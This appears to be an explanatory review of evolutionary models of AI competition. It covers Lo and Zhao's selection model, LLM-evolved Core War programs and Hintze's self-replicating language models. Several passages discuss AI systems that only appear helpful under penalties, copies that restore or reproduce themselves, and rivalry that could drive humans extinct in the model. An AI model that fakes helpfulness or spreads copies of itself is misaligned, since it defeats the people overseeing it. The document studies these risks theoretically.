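| How often people correctly decide which copies to restore | AI's ability to restore itself, relative to people's | Copies that selection favours being helpful |
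|---|---|---|
| 100% | none | 20% |
| 95% | none | 15% |
| 85% | none | 0% |
| 100% | one tenth | 10% |
| 100% | one quarter | 0% |

Even in the first row, the lineage gives people only 2% of its resources in normal times, because a fifth of the copies each give up a tenth of theirs. If restoration is the only reward for helping, this share can't exceed the chance of a failure. The other 98% goes into reproduction, but not all of that is rivalry, and the model doesn't separate ordinary growth from efforts to beat other lineages.

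Regular rewards can have a much larger effect. If people judge correctly 90% of the time, a helpful copy is 80 percentage points more likely to be rewarded than an unhelpful one. A reward equal to 15% of a copy's normal output then gives helpful copies an average advantage of 12%, more than the 10% they give up, so selection favours helpfulness in every copy. Lo and Zhao compare this to Hamilton's rule for kin selection, with people's accuracy in rewarding helpful copies acting much like relatedness.

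People may not survive if only some AI copies are helpful. Suppose a helpful copy does people as much good as an unhelpful one does harm, AI can outgrow the human population without human support, and AI's influence grows without limit as AI becomes more common. People then survive in the long run if more than half of the copies are helpful and die out if less than half are, so the 20% in the table would be too low.

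The outcome can also depend on luck. A growing human population can restore more AI copies, which makes helping people more worthwhile, but a growing AI population makes any shortage of helpfulness more harmful. In one set of 1,000 simulations that differed only in the timing of failures, people won this race within ten human generations 52% of the time. If AI can't restore itself at all, it can't drive people to extinction in the model, because its own numbers fall as theirs do. The same dependence prevents evolutionary suicide in the model where predators eat only one kind of prey.

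Each side of the arrangement can also weaken. AI systems may put resources into restoring themselves, or become so numerous that people can restore only a few of them. People who spend effort rewarding helpful systems may lose out to people who enjoy the benefits without rewarding them.

Penalties may help, but only within a certain range. In one of Lo and Zhao's examples, selection favours real helpfulness if systems judged unhelpful lose between about 12% and 56% of their offspring. Selfishness remains more advantageous under a lighter penalty, while a heavier one favours systems that only appear helpful, because real helpers lose offspring whenever people misjudge them.

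The effects of control may also disappear quickly once it ends. Suppose that people no longer reward helpfulness, failures are rare, and helpful systems leave 5% fewer offspring per generation than selfish ones. If 50 AI generations pass in one human generation, the ratio of helpful to selfish systems falls to about 8% of its former value in that time. Lo and Zhao treat their results as theoretical conditions, not forecasts, because nobody knows the real values of quantities such as people's accuracy or the effect of AI on human population size. The systems in their model also can't plan or negotiate.

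### Programs that fight for a computer's memory

Core War is a game in which short programs called warriors share the memory of a simulated computer. Warriors can copy themselves, search for opponents or overwrite an opponent's instructions to make it crash. In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) used a large language model to write warriors and revise them many times. They tested each version in battle and kept the best warrior of each behavioural type so that the search did not narrow too soon.

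A warrior's score depended on outlasting its opponents. A battle between two warriors awarded 2 points at a steady rate over its full length, split equally between the warriors still alive. If one crashed a quarter of the way through, it scored 0.25 and the survivor scored 1.75.

In the first experiment, the researchers evolved a separate warrior against each of 294 warriors written by people. All but 11 of the 294 lost to or tied with at least one evolved warrior, but the average evolved warrior beat or tied with only 28% of them. Most had become specialists against the opponent they evolved to fight.

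The second experiment consisted of 96 runs, each with a different starting warrior. In each round, the researchers evolved a new warrior to defeat all the previous winners of that run. Over the rounds, the warriors performed better against a test set of 317 warriors written by people. Warriors from different runs also began to perform more alike, although their code did not become more similar. This convergence in performance was weak and visible only across many runs.

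When each new warrior had to beat only the latest winner, many sets of three warriors beat each other in a cycle, as in rock, paper, scissors. Evolving against up to ten past winners reduced the number of these cycles by 77%, shifting the contest from fluctuation towards general improvement. Living things don't have to keep beating extinct opponents, however, so natural arms races may cycle more. The experiment's design also partly caused the slowdown in change within each run, because each new opponent mattered less as the list grew.

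Kumar and colleagues recorded how many processes each warrior started and how much memory it used. The most successful warriors ran many processes at once, which made them hard to kill. But the researchers did not measure what share of a warrior's instructions went into beating opponents. Waste would not show up in the scores either, because as long as one warrior survives, the total is the same however hard they fight. A version of the experiment in which warriors also had useful work to do could show how much of that work rivalry displaced.

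### Language models that reproduce

The warriors evolved because researchers selected them and a language model rewrote them. In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, Hintze (2026) asked whether language models could themselves reproduce and evolve. Most of the experiments used very small models in a sealed environment and compared several forms of reproduction.

The small models could reproduce, and selection improved them and adapted them to narrow niches. In one line that Hintze followed for three generations, 43 of 60 offspring were exact copies of their parents, and the errors in the other 17 were all fatal. In another line, a harmless error passed to all the offspring examined. Inheritance was reliable, but useful variation was harder to obtain. Under one form of reproduction, lines broke down, stopped changing, or adapted a little and then stalled.

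Most mutations that have any effect are harmful, so selection tends to reduce mutation rates. Organisms can't eliminate errors when copying their genes, but a computer can copy a file perfectly. A model that reproduces only by perfect copying can spread but can't evolve, because its copies don't vary. Hintze suggests that this may limit how far self-replicating models adapt. They could still change if people or other AI systems redesigned them.

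According to Hintze, it is not yet technically or economically feasible for a large model to reproduce by teaching a new model what it knows. The study is also a small example of AI doing AI research, since Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the code and ran every experiment, while Hintze prompted it and checked the results.

Hintze's five questions cover reproduction, inheritance, adaptation and expense, but not how much of its resources a model would use to beat other models. Neither experiment therefore tests the fifth step of the argument directly.

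### What the biological models suggest

Any estimate of the resources AI lineages would devote to rivalry has to be inferred from models of other competitors. Going by those models, exact copies would probably compete little with one another, as close kin do, while unrelated lineages may compete hard.

Suppose a data centre runs 10,000 copies of each of two unrelated AI models, and many other data centres hold similar mixtures. Any two copies in a data centre have about an even chance of being identical, so each copy's relatedness to the whole group is about 0.5. Frank's formula then predicts that competition will destroy half of what the group could produce, the same share as in a group of two unrelated individuals. The loss grows with the number of unrelated models but barely depends on the number of copies of each.

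Identical copies of an AI system will show restraint towards one another only if a designer builds it in or selection favours lineages whose copies waste less on competing with each other. Such selection requires less wasteful lineages to gain computing power from more wasteful ones. If copies of the same model compete only among themselves for a fixed amount of computing power, restraint may spread no better than it does among male fig wasps. Owners may also give identical copies opposing goals.

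As in the contest models, competition between lineages can be more intense when there are only a few large rivals and relative success matters most, because a lineage that harms a rival shares the benefit with few others.

Competitors should also devote more resources to competing if small advantages are decisive. AI competition might work this way if the best system attracts nearly all the customers, or if a slightly better system can design a much better successor. Competition would be less intense if users wanted many different kinds of system, or if luck often decided which one succeeded.

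Outside enforcement could reduce the waste, as policing does in a honeybee colony. Data centre owners, for example, could refuse to run systems that harm others. But policing can hide competitiveness without removing it, and Lo and Zhao use their model to give a similar warning about AI systems that only appear helpful.

Even without enforcement, a lineage that has to keep improving needs resources to design its successors. In Harris's terms, giving up this work would lower the fitness of its descendants. The stable share of resources spent on rivalry should therefore stay below 100% unless a lineage's future depends almost entirely on winning computing power now.

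### What planners can do that trees cannot

Unlike trees, which can't agree to stay short, AI systems capable of designing their successors, or the people who own them, might see that a race will leave everyone worse off and look for a way to avoid it. This is the main reason to doubt that the biological results carry over to AI.

The simplest way to avoid the waste is for both sides to agree to spend nothing and split the prize. Foreseeing the waste doesn't secure this agreement by itself, because either side can gain by spending a little while the other spends nothing. The students in the experiment by Duffy and colleagues could calculate their expected earnings and still overspent.

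A bargain therefore needs a way to check that each side is keeping it. Unlike animals, AI systems might let others inspect their code or records of how they use computing power. But Boudry and Friederich point out that people can't yet read much of what goes on inside these systems, so inspecting the code may reveal little about how a system will behave. It may be easier to verify how much computing power a system uses than what it intends to do with it.

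Two lineages might also merge by designing a joint successor. If it replaced both, its copies would be as closely related as clones and would have little reason to compete. Long-separated biological species can rarely do anything similar. Harris's model leaves merging out.

Planners can also delay spending on what they value. Suppose two equal populations could each double their resources every year. If one spends a little on its goals each year and grows by a factor of only 1.9, after 50 years it will have about 7% of their combined resources. If it matches its rival's growth instead, it will still have half, which it can then spend on its goals. Selection for fast growth would not have removed those goals, because until then the population would have behaved almost the same as one that wanted only to grow.

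This is a good reply to the fear that only beings with no other goals would survive, but a weaker one to the fear of waste, because both populations put everything into growth for 50 years. If faster growth permanently uses up resources, much less may be left when the race ends. If the race never ends, the patient population can never safely stop putting everything into growth.

Boudry and Friederich ask why superintelligent AI systems would leave their evolution to blind selection when they could plan it. A single system in control of all the others probably wouldn't. But when many planners compete, none of them controls the result, and selection can act on their plans. Lineages that hold back or honour agreements may lose computing power to lineages that don't. Restraint can persist only if it slows their growth only slightly or if others protect those who practise it.

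A lineage's goals may also change during a long race. One that kept redesigning itself could keep up, but each new design might alter its goals a little, including its willingness to stop competing. Exact copying would preserve the original goals but prevent improvement, so the lineage might fall behind.

An agreement would also have to bind new competitors. AI lineages that had agreed to limit the resources they put into competition would need a way to stop a newcomer that had not, just as farmers have to keep taller plants out of a field of short wheat. Doing so would use some of the resources the agreement saved.
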